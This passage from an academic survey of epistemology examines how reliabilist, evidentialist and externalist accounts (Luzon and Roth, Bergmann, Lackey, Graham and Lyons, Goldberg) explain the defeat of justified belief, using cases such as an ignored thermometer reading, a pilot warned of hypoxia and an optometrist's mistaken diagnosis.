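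Beddor replies that the defence has to work whenever someone gets a good reason to drop a belief and keeps it anyway. The rule for typing processes must put the process in a reliable type before the person gets the reason and in an unreliable type afterwards, and the leading rules don't do this. One types processes by everyday categories, but people would ordinarily say that Consuela saw the vase, not that she saw it in combination with testimony against what she saw. Another types processes by their causes and leaves out whatever makes no difference to the belief. If Consuela wrongly takes her informant to be completely unreliable, his remark has no effect on her confidence, so this rule leaves the remark out. Beddor adds that typing processes is hard enough without having to account for defeat, and that an account of defeat that works with several ways of typing would be better.

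### Blizzards and warnings

Loughrist (2021), in *Defeaters and the generality problem*, thinks that reliabilists can't separate the problem of defeat from the generality problem and don't need to. Eyesight is generally reliable, but a belief formed by peering into a white-out blizzard isn't justified, so any acceptable rule for classifying ways of forming beliefs must already distinguish seeing in a blizzard from seeing in clear air. Loughrist argues that a rule that handles all the cases without defeaters will also classify the believer's method as unreliable in the cases with them. On this view, defeat is a special case of the generality problem, and a reliabilist who solves that problem doesn't need a separate account of defeat.

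Loughrist also denies that every part of a method has to be a cause of the belief. Suppose someone in dim light judges that a grey object is grey. He would have believed the same in bright light, so Loughrist concludes that the dimness is part of his method but not a cause of his belief. A warning that Consuela ignores could be part of her method in the same way. Luzon and Roth (2025), in *Reliabilism and Defeat*, answer that the dimness probably is a cause. (The draft is unsigned, but Roth, a doctoral student at New York University, lists it on his website as joint work with Bar Luzon.) The dim light and the object's colour would each have been enough to make the object look grey, so the belief has two sufficient causes. The warning that Consuela ignores is not a sufficient cause of her belief.

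The comparison with blizzards has another weakness. People make mistakes in blizzards because snow makes things harder to see, but the informant's remark didn't make the vase any harder to see, and the light was good all along. In this respect Consuela resembles Smith at her window. Identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction usually goes wrong, but nobody holds that against Smith, because the obstruction was transparent. Trusting one's eyes against a warning often goes wrong too, but the warning Consuela received was false. To give the usual verdicts, a rule has to take the transparency of the glass into account and ignore the falsity of the warning. An internalist can easily explain the difference, because Smith can tell that she is seeing through the glass and Consuela can't tell that the warning is false. A reliabilist needs an explanation that doesn't depend on what either woman can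 tell.

### Una and Bianca on Mars

Luzon and Roth approach this question by asking which beliefs are similar to the one being assessed. They take reliabilism to be the view that a belief is justified if similar beliefs are, or would be, mostly true, and they use cases of defeat to work out what "similar" should mean. In their main example, Una and Bianca are on Mars with a reliable thermometer. They take a reading and believe it. Bianca then takes a second reading, which disagrees with the first. She stores the second value but ignores it and keeps her belief.

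Most people think that Bianca's belief becomes unjustified at this point and that Una's stays justified. But both women would be wrong if, and only if, the first reading was wrong, so it is puzzling how Bianca's belief could be less reliable. One could conclude that it isn't, and that Bianca is still justified. But then she could presumably use her belief to infer that the second reading was misleading, and so discredit that reading without checking anything.

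Reliabilists have good reasons to group beliefs by their causes, which makes it harder to call Bianca's belief unreliable. Luzon and Roth use an example of Robert Nozick's, in which a grandmother sees her grandson and believes that he is alive. He nearly died that morning, and if he had, his parents would have told her that he was well and she would have believed them. Her actual belief is still justified despite the false one she might have had, apparently because sight caused the actual belief and testimony would have caused the false one. If only the causes of a belief matter, Bianca's second reading doesn't matter, because it has no part in causing her belief.

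Luzon and Roth therefore compare whole states of mind, how they came about, and the belief's place in them. Bianca remembers the second reading, so it is part of her state of mind whether or not it affects what she believes about the temperature.

Another obstacle is that some methods seem to guarantee truth. You can't see that it is raining unless it is raining. In an example from Timothy Williamson, you look into an urn and see one red ball and one black ball. You then draw a ball a thousand times, putting it back each time, and always get red. You still believe, correctly, that there is a black ball in the urn. If your method is remembering what you saw, it can't produce a false belief, even if we redescribe it as remembering what you saw while ignoring a thousand draws. Luzon and Roth conclude that the truth of a belief can't be an important respect of similarity. They suggest that, other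 things being equal, later links in the causal chain matter more than earlier ones, so your memories and experiences matter more than the actual colours of the balls. They also give weight to general facts about how the links depend on one another, such as how reliable your eyesight is.

These two changes lead to a view that they call Global Reliabilism:

> A belief is justified if and only if the chance-expectation of the share of truths among globally similar beliefs is high enough.

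Beliefs are globally similar when they have similar places in states of mind with similar causal histories. The chance-expectation is the average share of true beliefs across the ways things could go, weighted by how likely each way is.

Suppose the thermometer is right nine times in ten, its errors are independent, and two wrong readings never agree. In a hundred pairs of readings, both will be right about 81 times, only the first about 9 times, only the second about 9 times, and neither about once. The readings conflict in 19 pairs, and the first reading is right in only 9 of those. Una's belief is similar to beliefs based on a single reading, nine in ten of which are true. Bianca's is similar to beliefs that people keep despite a conflicting reading, slightly fewer than half of which are true. Both women would still be wrong in exactly the same circumstances, but under Global Reliabilism,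 the evaluation of each belief depends on a different group of cases.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A pilot flying to New York reads her dials and works out that she has enough fuel. Flight control then warns her that at her altitude she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that would ruin her ability to do the calculation without her noticing. In fact she isn't hypoxic and her calculation was correct.

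The warning that a pilot may be hypoxic (short of oxygen) is a higher-order defeater, like the sleepless night of the doctor who reads test results. Luzon and Roth, who take the pilot example from Adam Elga, use probabilities to show why it is hard to explain how such a warning defeats a belief. Let D be what the dials show, S the claim that there is enough fuel, and H the claim that the pilot is hypoxic. The probability of S given D, P(S | D), is high, and so is P(S | D and H), because hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank. By contrast, learning that there is a red light in a room with a red-looking wall lowers the probability that the wall is red. So if inferring S from D is a reliable method, inferring S from D and H seems to be one too.

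Luzon and Roth respond that similar beliefs can have different contents, which reliabilists have to accept anyway. Suppose a logician fills a bag with a hundred slips of paper, half stating theorems and half stating the negations of theorems. You draw a slip that happens to state a theorem, and you believe it without checking. Your belief couldn't have been false, since theorems can't be false, but it is clearly unreliable. It must be unreliable because you might easily have drawn another slip and believed something false.

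Similarly, the pilot's belief should be grouped with other conclusions that pilots reach from dial readings, including those about other destinations and amounts of fuel. Most of these are true, so her belief starts out justified. Pilots whom flight control has warned about hypoxia reach false conclusions much more often. On Global Reliabilism, the warning therefore defeats her belief, even though it contains no information about the fuel. The same reasoning would apply to Tom, whose professor says that his sound proof contains a mistake, because many of the results that students claim to have proved against expert advice are false.

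Global Reliabilism thus gives the same explanation for rebutting, undercutting and higher-order defeat. Luzon and Roth treat a person's thermometer, eyes and judgment as instruments, and evidence against any of them matters only if it is associated with a higher rate of error. A warning about hypoxia therefore defeats a belief in some cases but not others. If flight control sent the same warning to every pilot every hour, receiving it would not be associated with more error.

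### Evidence that would help without being used

Luzon and Roth then reject Global Reliabilism because ignored evidence can also raise the share of true beliefs. In their example, you dislike somebody and therefore believe something he said was dumb. You then get excellent reasons to think it was dumb, but you ignore them and keep believing it out of dislike. Your belief is still unjustified, but most people who have such good reasons and hold such a belief are right, so Global Reliabilism implies that your belief has become justified. They call this uplift.

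Uplift could happen on Mars too. A third astronaut might guess the temperature, take a reading that matches her guess, and ignore the reading because she trusts her guesses more than any instrument. Nearly all guesses that a good thermometer confirms are true, but she is still only guessing. If a conflicting reading counts against Bianca even though she ignores it, it is hard to see why a confirming reading that this astronaut ignores shouldn't count in her favour.

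An obvious remedy is to require beliefs to be both locally and globally reliable. Luzon and Roth call a belief locally reliable if beliefs with similar causes tend to be true, and globally reliable if beliefs held in similar states of mind tend to be true. Guesses are not locally reliable, and beliefs that people keep despite a conflicting reading are not globally reliable.

But this isn't enough, because a belief can meet both standards by coincidence. Suppose you expect a coin to land heads about half the time because you think it is fair. You flip it repeatedly, and it alternates perfectly between heads and tails, but you still think it is fair. Your total evidence supports your prediction, since an alternating coin lands heads half the time, but the prediction doesn't seem justified when you base it on the belief that the coin is fair.

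In a 1985 paper, Feldman and Conee proposed a stricter test for evidentialists. A belief must rest on a part of one's evidence that supports it, and every larger part that includes the first must support it too. Luzon and Roth think this is too strict. Suppose a teacher has 40 students and counts the class as going well if more than 80 per cent of them are doing well. She has evidence about every student, but checks only ten at random and finds that nine are doing well. In the whole class, 34 are. Her belief that the class is going well seems justified. But her evidence about those ten and the five other struggling students, taken together, doesn't support it, because only nine of the 15 are doing well.

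Their own solution, Explanatory Reliabilism, requires a belief to be locally and globally reliable "for a (sufficiently) shared reason", where a reason is an explanation. A random sample is a good guide to the class because of what the class is like, so the same facts explain why the teacher's belief meets both standards. The coin prediction fails this requirement because the general behaviour of fair coins explains why it is locally reliable, while the pattern of this coin explains why it is globally reliable.

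### What the second standard achieves

Explanatory Reliabilism gives the right verdicts in these cases, but it again has two clauses. Local reliability plays the role of prima facie justification, and global reliability that of the no-defeater condition. Luzon and Roth admit they are somewhat disappointed that they had to change the structure of reliabilism. But they can now state the no-defeater condition in terms of truth, chance and similarity, without mentioning what else the believer could have done.

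That gain matters for the cases that caused trouble for ARP. Harry could predict Unger's sceptical advice but isn't thinking about it. People with such a dormant talent are usually right about the trees in front of them, so his belief should remain justified. Clarence has heard Victor, the head of department, say that the department cancelled the job search. People who disbelieve what a head of department tells them about the department are usually wrong, so Clarence's belief should be defeated, whether or not he could ever bring himself to trust Victor. Even someone who has never learned to trust anyone's word would lose justification by ignoring three honest people, which the warrant and reasons accounts have difficulty explaining.

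The problem returns if Victor speaks Hungarian. Clarence doesn't understand the language, but he remembers the sounds, so they are part of his state of mind. If the similar beliefs are those held by people who have heard these sounds from a head of department, most of them are false, and a remark Clarence couldn't understand has defeated his belief. To avoid this, Luzon and Roth would have to make similarity depend on what Clarence understood, and explain why sounds he remembers but can't interpret don't count. They hope that causal structure alone will determine what counts, but admit that they don't know what the relevant causes have in common. They therefore haven't yet met Conee and Feldman's demand for a general rule.

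The requirement that local and global reliability share an explanation is also hard to apply. Suppose Bianca takes ten more readings after the second, all of which agree with the first, and she ignores those too. Her belief is now locally and globally reliable, and the accuracy of the same thermometer explains both, so Explanatory Reliabilism appears to imply that it is justified again. Feldman and Conee held that someone in this position must take the wider evidence into account. That seems right, because Bianca would have kept her belief whatever the ten readings had been.

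Luzon and Roth reject accounts based on reasons partly because they think the notion of a reason is epistemic and itself needs explaining. That objection has little force against Beddor's 2021 view, which defines reasons by reliable processes. Luzon and Roth also argue that what a piece of evidence supports depends on the rest of one's evidence. If a friend gives you an excuse for missing your birthday party, you have some reason to think she wanted to come. If she gives you a different excuse on another day, the two together suggest she didn't. Global similarity already accommodates this because it never weighs each excuse separately. Beddor could reply that both excuses together are a single input to a reliable process, but he would then have to explain when to treat evidence together and when separately.

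### Can an objection change what a belief rests on?

In 2020, Jan Constantin proposed a different solution that keeps the traditional focus on causes. The process that formed a belief is usually over by the time a defeater arrives, but what sustains the belief can still change. According to his Replacement Principle, a person who registers the tension between her belief and a defeater begins to compare the support for each. This comparison can then replace the original process as the basis of the belief. If she keeps the belief because she gave the defeater too little weight, the comparison was unreliable and the belief is no longer justified.

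On this account, Consuela's belief about the vase rested on her eyesight until the informant spoke. If she considered his remark and dismissed it for no good reason, her belief now rests on that poor reasoning. Constantin can explain why she seems irrational without making rationality a further condition on justification, because irrational reasoning is unreliable. His account also appears to avoid uplift. A reading that confirms a guess creates no tension, so it wouldn't prompt a comparison, and the belief would still rest on the guess.

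The account depends on the comparison taking place, and Luzon and Roth agree with Maria Lasonen-Aarnio that it is not clear that it must. Suppose a man believes a forecast of rain, then looks out of the window and sees plainly that it isn't raining. He still believes the forecast, and is so stubborn that nothing would make him reconsider. If he never compares what he sees with what he heard, his belief still rests on the forecast alone, and forecasts are usually right. He would then keep his justification because he refused to reconsider, while a neighbour who reconsidered and reasoned badly would lose hers.

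Loughrist suggests in a note that if a process is completely insensitive to counter-evidence, the beliefs it produces are presumably unjustified even before any counter-evidence turns up. The stubborn man's belief would then be unjustified from the start, so looking out of the window would make no difference. The suggestion also would not cover a man who was open-minded when he heard the forecast and became stubborn only afterwards. Constantin could instead say that the refusal to reconsider now sustains the belief. But the man may not have refused anything, because it may never have occurred to him to reconsider.

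Clarence is harder to classify because he understands what Victor says but immediately disbelieves it. If that reaction counts as a comparison, hatred has distorted it, and his belief in the job opening is unjustified. If it doesn't count, his belief still rests only on Masha's word and is as well justified as it was before Victor spoke.

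## Must the believer accept an objection for it to count against her belief?

On a simpler account of Clarence's case, only what he thinks of his own belief matters. If he never comes to think that anything is wrong with expecting a job opening, nothing defeats his belief, whatever Victor said. Michael Bergmann's version of externalism has a condition of this kind.

### What Bergmann requires

In *Justification without awareness*, Bergmann (2006) argues that a belief can be justified even if the believer isn't aware of anything that justifies it. He thinks internalists demand awareness because they take scientific and theoretical beliefs as their ideal, while externalists start from children's ordinary beliefs in obvious facts.

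Bergmann keeps one internal condition, a particular reading of the no-defeater condition. In *Internalism, externalism and the no-defeater condition* (Bergmann 1997), a belief meets this condition if and only if the believer does not think the belief is defeated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later held that a person has a defeater if she consciously takes her belief to be epistemically inappropriate, which means that she takes herself to have good reasons to deny it or to distrust its grounds. The reasons don't have to be good, since she has a defeater if and only if she thinks they are.

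The condition involves only limited access. Someone who consciously thinks her belief is bad can tell that she thinks so, but she may have no access to how reliable the belief's source is or to what caused her low opinion of the belief. As with other no-defeater conditions, she needs no access to meet this one.

Bergmann (2005), in *Defeaters and Higher-Level Requirements*, also explains why so many philosophers think a justified believer must hold a favourable view of her belief's credentials. By definition, a belief isn't justified if the believer has a defeater for it. As it happens, people can often avoid having defeaters only by holding such a view. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johnny believes that he will turn into a zombie when he dies. On reflection he can't find any reason for believing this, and he realises that it is the sort of belief one needs a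 reason for. He now has a defeater, which a good opinion of his grounds would have prevented. According to Bergmann, internalists mistake this common way of avoiding defeat for a part of justification itself.

The requirement that the low opinion be conscious matters. Bergmann describes a man with a cognitive disorder who thinks that anything he hears between 4:15 and 4:30 in the afternoon is highly unreliable. His alarm wakes him from a nap at 4:20, and some workmen in his front yard tell him truthfully that they have come to work on his water line. He believes them, though he would have dismissed what they said if he had thought about the time. Bergmann argues that most people would say the man knows what the workmen are doing, so a doubt that he would have had only on reflection doesn't count. But the example is persuasive partly because the doubt is silly. If a doctor had shown the man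 good evidence that he badly mishears people just after waking, and he had forgotten it, it would be less obvious that he knows.

In *Defeatism Defeated*, Baker-Hytch and Benton argue that an externalist who adds an internalist condition ends up with a "gerrymandered" picture, because the condition has no connection with the reliability or safety that she thinks matters everywhere else. Bergmann can answer that defeated beliefs are unjustified by definition. But that is true on any account of defeaters, so it doesn't support his claim that whether a person has a defeater depends on her opinion of her belief.

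### Alice and the optometrist

Jennifer Lackey, who developed her views on defeat in her work on testimony, allows for defeaters that the believer has refused to accept. She distinguishes two kinds:

- A doxastic defeater is a doubt or belief that the person has, and which indicates that her belief is false or that its source is unreliable.
- A normative defeater is a doubt or belief of the same sort that she doesn't have but ought to have, given evidence she already possesses.

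According to Graham and Lyons, Lackey counts a claim q as a normative defeater for a person's belief if and only if (1) she has evidence that justifies her in believing q, (2) q would be a doxastic defeater if she believed it, and (3) she ought to believe q. Other philosophers use "normative defeater" differently, for evidence that a person should have acquired but didn't.

In Lackey's main example, an otherwise reliable optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her vision is almost completely unreliable. Alice refuses to accept his diagnosis without any rational basis for doing so. As she leaves his office, she sees a car accident on Michigan Avenue and correctly believes that there has been one.

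Alice has no doxastic defeater, because she doesn't believe that her vision is unreliable. But the optometrist's testimony justifies her in believing that it is, and Lackey thinks she ought to believe it. That belief would count against everything she seems to see, so she has a normative defeater. Her belief about the accident is therefore unjustified, even though her eyes are excellent.

Most people would agree that something is wrong with Alice's belief, but on Bergmann's account she has no defeater, because she doesn't take her belief to be defeated. He could appeal instead to the part of his theory that ties justification to the proper function of a person's faculties, and say that someone whose mind was working properly would have begun to doubt her eyesight when the optometrist spoke. But Alice's belief about the accident came from her eyes, which are working properly, and the malfunction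 is in how she responded to the optometrist. In *Proper function and defeating experiences*, Johnson (2011) presses a general objection of this sort, arguing that proper function theories as they stand cannot account for experiences that should make a person believe she has a defeater but don't.

### Can a groundless doubt defeat a belief?

Bergmann's condition may be too lenient toward Alice, but it may also be too harsh on people whose doubts have no basis. Lackey faces this second problem too, since she holds that a doxastic defeater doesn't have to be true, justified or even rational.

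Graham and Lyons test this with cases in which a person holds a belief on very strong evidence, and then wishful thinking, a brain tumour or radiation gives her a contrary belief for which she has no evidence. Suppose, for instance, that a woman has just spoken on the phone to her brother, who is in Lisbon, but her wish to see him makes her believe that he is downstairs in the kitchen. She knows that he can't be in both places, so her beliefs are inconsistent, and the belief about the kitchen fits Lackey's definition of a doxastic defeater for the belief about Lisbon. Unless something else defeats the belief about the kitchen, Lackey's view implies that she is no longer justified in thinking that he is in Lisbon.

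Graham and Lyons find it incredible that the woman should stop believing that her brother is in the kitchen and go on believing that he is in Lisbon. They conclude that unjustified doubts and beliefs defeat nothing. A justified belief can defeat another because it changes what the person's evidence supports, not because the two beliefs are inconsistent. They also notice that Lackey usually speaks of "undefeated" doxastic defeaters, which suggests that a doubt loses its force once the person has good evidence against it. It would be strange if a doubt lost its force for that reason but kept it when it had no support to begin with.

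A defender of Lackey can reply that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that its source is no good. This reply is most persuasive when the doubt concerns reliability. Suppose Alice's sister has never seen an optometrist, but a brain tumour has convinced her that she is going blind. She sees the same accident as Alice. She believes that there has been an accident, but also that her eyes can't be trusted and that she has nothing else to go on. Something is clearly wrong with this combination, and it may seem that she shouldn't believe what her eyes show her, given what she thinks of them.

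Graham and Lyons accept that the combination is irrational, but deny that this shows the belief about the accident is at fault. Rationality requires Alice's sister not to hold both views, and she can meet that requirement by giving up either one. Graham and Lyons compare someone who believes, for no good reason, that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Given that belief, he ought to be willing to put his hand in. But it isn't rational for him to do so, because the belief isn't rational. Even a coherence theorist, who thinks beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, would tell Alice's sister to give up whichever view fits worse with her other beliefs.

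According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergmann replies by distinguishing how a person should revise her beliefs from whether a belief is currently justified. If I irrationally believe that I am a brain in a vat, I should drop that belief. Until I do, he says, my belief that I have hands is unjustified.

Tiozzo (2025), in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, gives a fuller defence by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A belief is substantively rational if it is the right response to the person's evidence, and structurally rational if it coheres with her other attitudes. His example is a man who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but doesn't believe that he himself can fly. The man seems to make two mistakes, since he believes without evidence that he is Superman and then fails to draw the obvious conclusion. Tiozzo proposes that evidence defeats substantive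 rationality, and groundless beliefs defeat structural rationality. One objection is that Alice's sister could restore coherence by dropping her doubt. Tiozzo answers that "the damage to the relevant belief is already done", so a doubt she later drops was still a real defeater while she held it.

This explains how long the defeat lasts, but not why the belief about the accident is defeated rather than the doubt, which is equally part of the incoherent combination. Tiozzo does say that a groundless belief can defeat another only if it fits well with the person's other beliefs. A gut feeling that an informant is shifty might pass that test, while the belief that one is a brain in a vat would clash with beliefs about gloves and fingernails. The woman's belief about the kitchen might also fail, in which case Tiozzo would agree with Graham and Lyons about her.

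Tiozzo also openly accepts an unwelcome consequence of his view, which is that if groundless beliefs can defeat, they can also justify. Plantinga borrowed from Descartes the example of a madman who believes that his head is made of glass. On Tiozzo's view, the madman is structurally justified in believing that he needs to wear a football helmet at all times, though he has no substantive justification for it. Structural justification is therefore different from what a reliabilist is trying to explain, because nobody thinks that such a belief is likely to be true. Graham and Lyons say that it is hard to see, in terms of reliability, why someone should ignore excellent eyesight because of a false and irrational belief about it. Luzon and Roth's global standard supports the same conclusion if the tumours that cause such doubts don't also damage sight, since people with the doubts will then see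 as well as anyone else.

So a reliabilist should say that the sister's belief about the accident remains justified even though she is incoherent. Madison's *On Social Defeat* reports James Pryor's terms for a position in between, on which unjustified beliefs may "oppose" or "obstruct" a justified one without defeating it.

### Does Alice have to believe the optometrist?

Unlike her sister, the original Alice has evidence against her eyesight and ignores it. Graham and Lyons agree with Lackey that ignored evidence defeats belief, but disagree about how. On Lackey's account, the optometrist's report matters because it creates a duty for Alice to believe that her vision is unreliable, and that belief, if she had it, would be a doxastic defeater. Graham and Lyons think neither the duty nor the belief is needed to explain the defeat, because what Alice seems to see and what the optometrist told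 her, taken together, don't adequately support the claim that there was an accident. In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025), who defends an evidentialist account of defeat, likewise holds that the optometrist's testimony is itself the defeater.

Limiting normative defeaters to claims that a person ought to believe also gives wrong results, because it leaves far too few of them. Evidence usually permits a person to believe something without obliging her to. Alice could respect the optometrist's report by suspending judgment about the accident, without believing that she can hardly see.

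Graham and Lyons give the example of David, who is indoors. Edwina calls from outside to say that it is raining, and he believes her. Then Fiona calls to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one more than the other, but he ignores Fiona and goes on believing that it is raining. His belief is plainly defeated. He doesn't believe that it is dry, so to explain the defeat Lackey has to say that he ought to believe it. But with one witness on each side, he should suspend judgment, so he isn't even permitted to believe that it is dry.

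Lackey can't repair the account by replacing "ought to believe" with "is permitted to believe". If I am obliged to do one thing, and doing it would oblige me to do another, then I am obliged to do the other. This doesn't follow if I am only permitted to do the first. For example, I am permitted to promise to lend you my car, and if I promised, I would be obliged to lend it. But I haven't promised, so I have no obligation to lend it.

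Her own definition gives her a better reply, because it mentions doubts as well as beliefs. David ought to doubt whether Edwina is right, even though he shouldn't believe that she is wrong. This handles the example, at least if a doubt of that kind is enough to "indicate" that his belief is false or unreliably formed. But the obvious reason he ought to doubt Edwina is that Fiona has contradicted her and his evidence no longer favours either of them. If so, Fiona's call has already defeated his belief, and the duty to doubt is one of the call's effects.

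A reliabilist can adopt this without the evidentialist's notion of support by using the warrants that Graham and Lyons put in place of evidence. Alice is able to believe what professionals tell her, and that process is reliable. If she applied it to the optometrist's report, she would come to believe that her vision is unreliable. She therefore has a warrant to believe that the grounds for her belief about the accident are inadequate, whether or not she ever believes it.

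### Believing an objection, and rejecting it with or without a reason

Suppose a chemist weighs a sample on a good balance and believes that it weighs 3.2 grams. A competent colleague tells her, sincerely but mistakenly, that the balance has been giving false readings. The three accounts differ over when her belief about the sample is defeated:

| What happens | Bergmann | Lackey | Graham and Lyons |
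| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She believes him and thinks her result unsound, but can't shake it off | defeated | defeated | defeated |
| She rejects what he says because she tested the balance that morning | not defeated | not defeated | not defeated |
| She rejects what he says for no reason | not defeated | defeated | defeated |
| He only asks "Are you sure?", as he asks everyone, and she panics and decides that the balance is faulty | defeated | defeated | not defeated |

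Alice's case, in the third row, shows that a person doesn't have to accept an objection for it to defeat her belief. The fourth row suggests that accepting one isn't enough either. The colleague's question is habitual and carries no information about the balance, so neither the question nor her own panic gives the chemist warrant to doubt the balance. In the first row she believes his definite report, but it would have had the same force if she had dismissed it. Bergmann's condition makes defeat depend on how easily the person is alarmed, so a thick-skinned chemist keeps her justification in the third row and a nervous one loses hers in the fourth.

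Much then depends on what counts as rejecting an objection for a reason. Albert Casullo points out that if groundless beliefs can act as defeaters, a stubborn person can protect her beliefs from every objection by deciding, on no evidence, that everyone who disagrees with her is untrustworthy. Tiozzo admits that she would then be safe from structural defeat, but holds that her evidence can still defeat her belief. Graham and Lyons hold that she gains no protection at all, because her low opinion of her critics gives her no warrant. If the chemist decides that her colleague is a liar because she dislikes his tie, she belongs in the third row of the table.

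Sometimes the only reason a person can offer is the belief under attack. Plantinga imagines that someone has stolen a letter from a department chairman's office. The evidence points to a man who had a motive, an opportunity and a record of such things, and a reliable colleague saw him nearby. The man clearly remembers spending the day in the woods. Plantinga thinks his memory is strong enough to withstand the evidence, so that he never acquires a defeater. That is plausible because nobody has given him any reason to distrust his memory. The chemist can't answer her colleague in the same way, because he has told her that the balance is faulty, and her figure of 3.2 grams came from that balance. If he had only offered a different figure for the weight, a very careful weighing might have been enough to override it.

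## Can evidence a person never had, but should have had, count against her belief?

Alice and the chemist both heard the evidence against their beliefs, so they had it whether or not they took it into account. Suppose instead that the optometrist had sent Alice his report in a letter, and she never opened it. She would have no reason to distrust her eyes, because she would not know what the letter said. Some philosophers think the unread report can still count against her belief if she should have opened the letter.

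### The letter under the doormat

Graham and Lyons give the example of a letter hidden under a doormat. The person who lives there doesn't know the letter exists, but for some reason she should look under the mat, and if she read the letter, she would have a defeater for one of her beliefs. Several philosophers call such a letter a normative defeater, but Lackey uses that term differently, so it is clearer to call the letter evidence she should have had. Graham and Lyons hold that it defeats nothing, because only states that a person is already in can give her a warrant.

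Madison traces the letter to a debate about knowledge. In 1973, Gilbert Harman imagined that your friend Donald says he is spending the summer in Italy, and you see him off at the airport. Donald wants you to think he is in California, so he writes letters saying he is there and has someone post them to you from San Francisco. Two of them are in the pile of post you are about to open. Harman held that you don't know Donald is in Italy, although you are right and have good grounds, because you could so easily read the misleading letters.

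John Pollock replied in 1986 that ease of access can't be the explanation. A letter under your doormat is as easy to reach as one in your post, yet it wouldn't stop you from knowing where Donald is. Pollock thought the difference was that people expect you to know what is in your post but don't expect you to look under your doormat. In 2004, Kevin Meeker showed that this is too simple. His character Amanda spends a night, after an emergency landing, in a country where people expect everyone to check under doormats for messages, but nobody tells her this. A letter under her mat doesn't seem to affect what she knows, so Meeker added that the expectation must be legitimate.

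One could agree with Harman that you don't know where Donald is and still call your belief justified, but Hilary Kornblith's example is about justification.

### The physicist who did not listen

Kornblith (1983) describes a headstrong young physicist who is presenting a paper when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. The physicist came for praise and can't bear criticism, so he pays no attention and doesn't hear the objection. Kornblith held that someone who wanted true beliefs would have listened. The physicist goes on believing his theory partly because he didn't listen, so Kornblith concluded that his belief is unjustified from then on.

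Goldman's restriction on ARP and Beddor's definition of an available process both lead to the opposite verdict. The physicist could not find the objection by searching his memory, because he never took it in, and asking his colleague to repeat it would be gathering new evidence.

A reliabilist can criticise the physicist in other ways. The physicist presumably noticed that a senior colleague stood up after his paper and talked for some time. If he knows that such colleagues usually stand up to object, and that their objections are often right, he already has some evidence against his theory, though much less than the objection itself would give him.

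A reliabilist could also consider how the physicist maintains his belief. Theories that people keep by shutting out criticism are probably false more often than theories that have survived it. Graf makes the related point that failings like the physicist's affect how reliably he forms beliefs as well as how well he does his job. This explanation doesn't rely on evidence the physicist never heard, but it doesn't quite match Kornblith's verdict. If the physicist was always going to ignore criticism, his belief was badly supported before his colleague spoke, and it would have been just as badly supported if the objection had been worthless.

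### What other people are entitled to expect

Sanford Goldberg gives the fullest defence of the view that missing evidence itself can defeat a belief. His *Should have known* (2017) begins with people whose jobs require them to know things. If a child gets lost on a nursery outing, the nursery worker should have known where she was, even if he now has no way of finding out. Goldberg says the same of a doctor who doesn't keep up with the journals, and of Kornblith's physicist, whose job includes weighing the evidence for and against his hypotheses.

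Other expectations apply to people whatever their job. Yang gives his partner Rodriguez a one-page shopping list, and Rodriguez carelessly misses some of the items. Yang is entitled to expect any healthy, literate adult to read a list properly, so Rodriguez should have known what was on it. Goldberg's general principle is that someone should have known a fact if she didn't know it and another person was entitled to expect something of her that required her to know it.

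He uses rubbish collection to explain what entitles people to such expectations. Melissa puts her bins out because the collectors come on Wednesdays. She is entitled to expect them because she takes part in a legitimate practice, and nobody could question her expectation without questioning the practice or its standards. A practice is legitimate only if it is established or recognised, people widely acknowledge its standards, and nobody has raised serious questions about whether it is proper. Melissa's expectation is more than a prediction, because she can complain if the collectors don't come.

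In a 2021 article that Matheson, in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, examines, Goldberg connects these expectations to defeat. His example is a couple, Jackie and Jill, who keep a shopping list on their refrigerator door. Jackie last read it three days ago, when it listed only apples. She goes to the shop without checking it again and believes that they need only apples, but the list now includes milk. Slightly simplified, Goldberg's condition is:

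A belief can fit a person's evidence and still lose its justification because of evidence she should have had. This happens if others are entitled to expect something of her in connection with the belief, she would have had more evidence if she had met that expectation, and her actual evidence and the missing evidence together do not justify the belief.

The missing evidence only has to be strong enough that someone who had it in addition to the believer's own evidence would no longer be justified. It doesn't have to show that the belief is false, and it could even be misleading. If Jill had written "milk" by mistake, Jackie's belief would be true but, on Goldberg's condition, still unjustified.

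In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), Goldberg argues that missing evidence can lower a person's justification but never raise it, even when she has good reason to think the evidence would support her. On his view, her belief can't be more justified than it is on her actual evidence, or than it would have been if she had also obtained the missing evidence and responded to it rationally.

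Goldberg calls the resulting view Epistemic Strict Liability, because a person is answerable for evidence she should have had, whatever reasons she had to think it harmless. In one of his later examples, a lawyer called Minh researched an area of law a year ago. He knows that it rarely changes, and a trusted colleague wrongly assures him that it hasn't. On Goldberg's view, that assurance doesn't protect Minh's belief, because his duty was to check.

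Goldberg holds that knowledge requires this kind of justification, so someone who loses it loses knowledge too. He lets a social failure affect justification because people depend on each other for information, and a person who lacks evidence she should have had exposes those who rely on her to a greater risk of error. A reliabilist can accept that reason. But the risk comes from not checking, and it is the same whether the unchecked evidence is favourable or unfavourable, whereas Goldberg's condition removes justification only when the evidence is unfavourable.

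### Expecting something of people who are not obliged to do it

Madison objects that others can be entitled to expect you to know something that you have no obligation to know. If a trustworthy local tells me that you grew up in this town, I may expect you to know its best restaurants, but if you actually arrived yesterday, it isn't true that you should know them. Likewise, Melissa is entitled to expect the collectors to empty her bins even if pranksters have camouflaged the bins so well that nobody can see them, but Madison denies that the collectors ought to have emptied them.

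Goldberg suggested to Madison that if I am entitled to expect someone to do something, then she ought to do it. Madison answers that this doesn't follow from Goldberg's account of entitlement. Goldberg could make it follow by having entitlement depend on the facts about the other person instead of on what I have heard about her. Then I was never entitled to expect a newcomer to know the restaurants, though I had every reason to think I was. But Goldberg would then have a similar difficulty with the case of the collectors, where he would need to explain when hidden bins cancel Melissa's entitlement.

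Madison thinks evidence makes the difference. If someone tells Amanda about the doormat custom, she has evidence that she should look, and a letter under her mat can then count against her belief. Madison agrees with Goldberg that the physicist lacks justification, but attributes this to the intellectual vice of arrogance.

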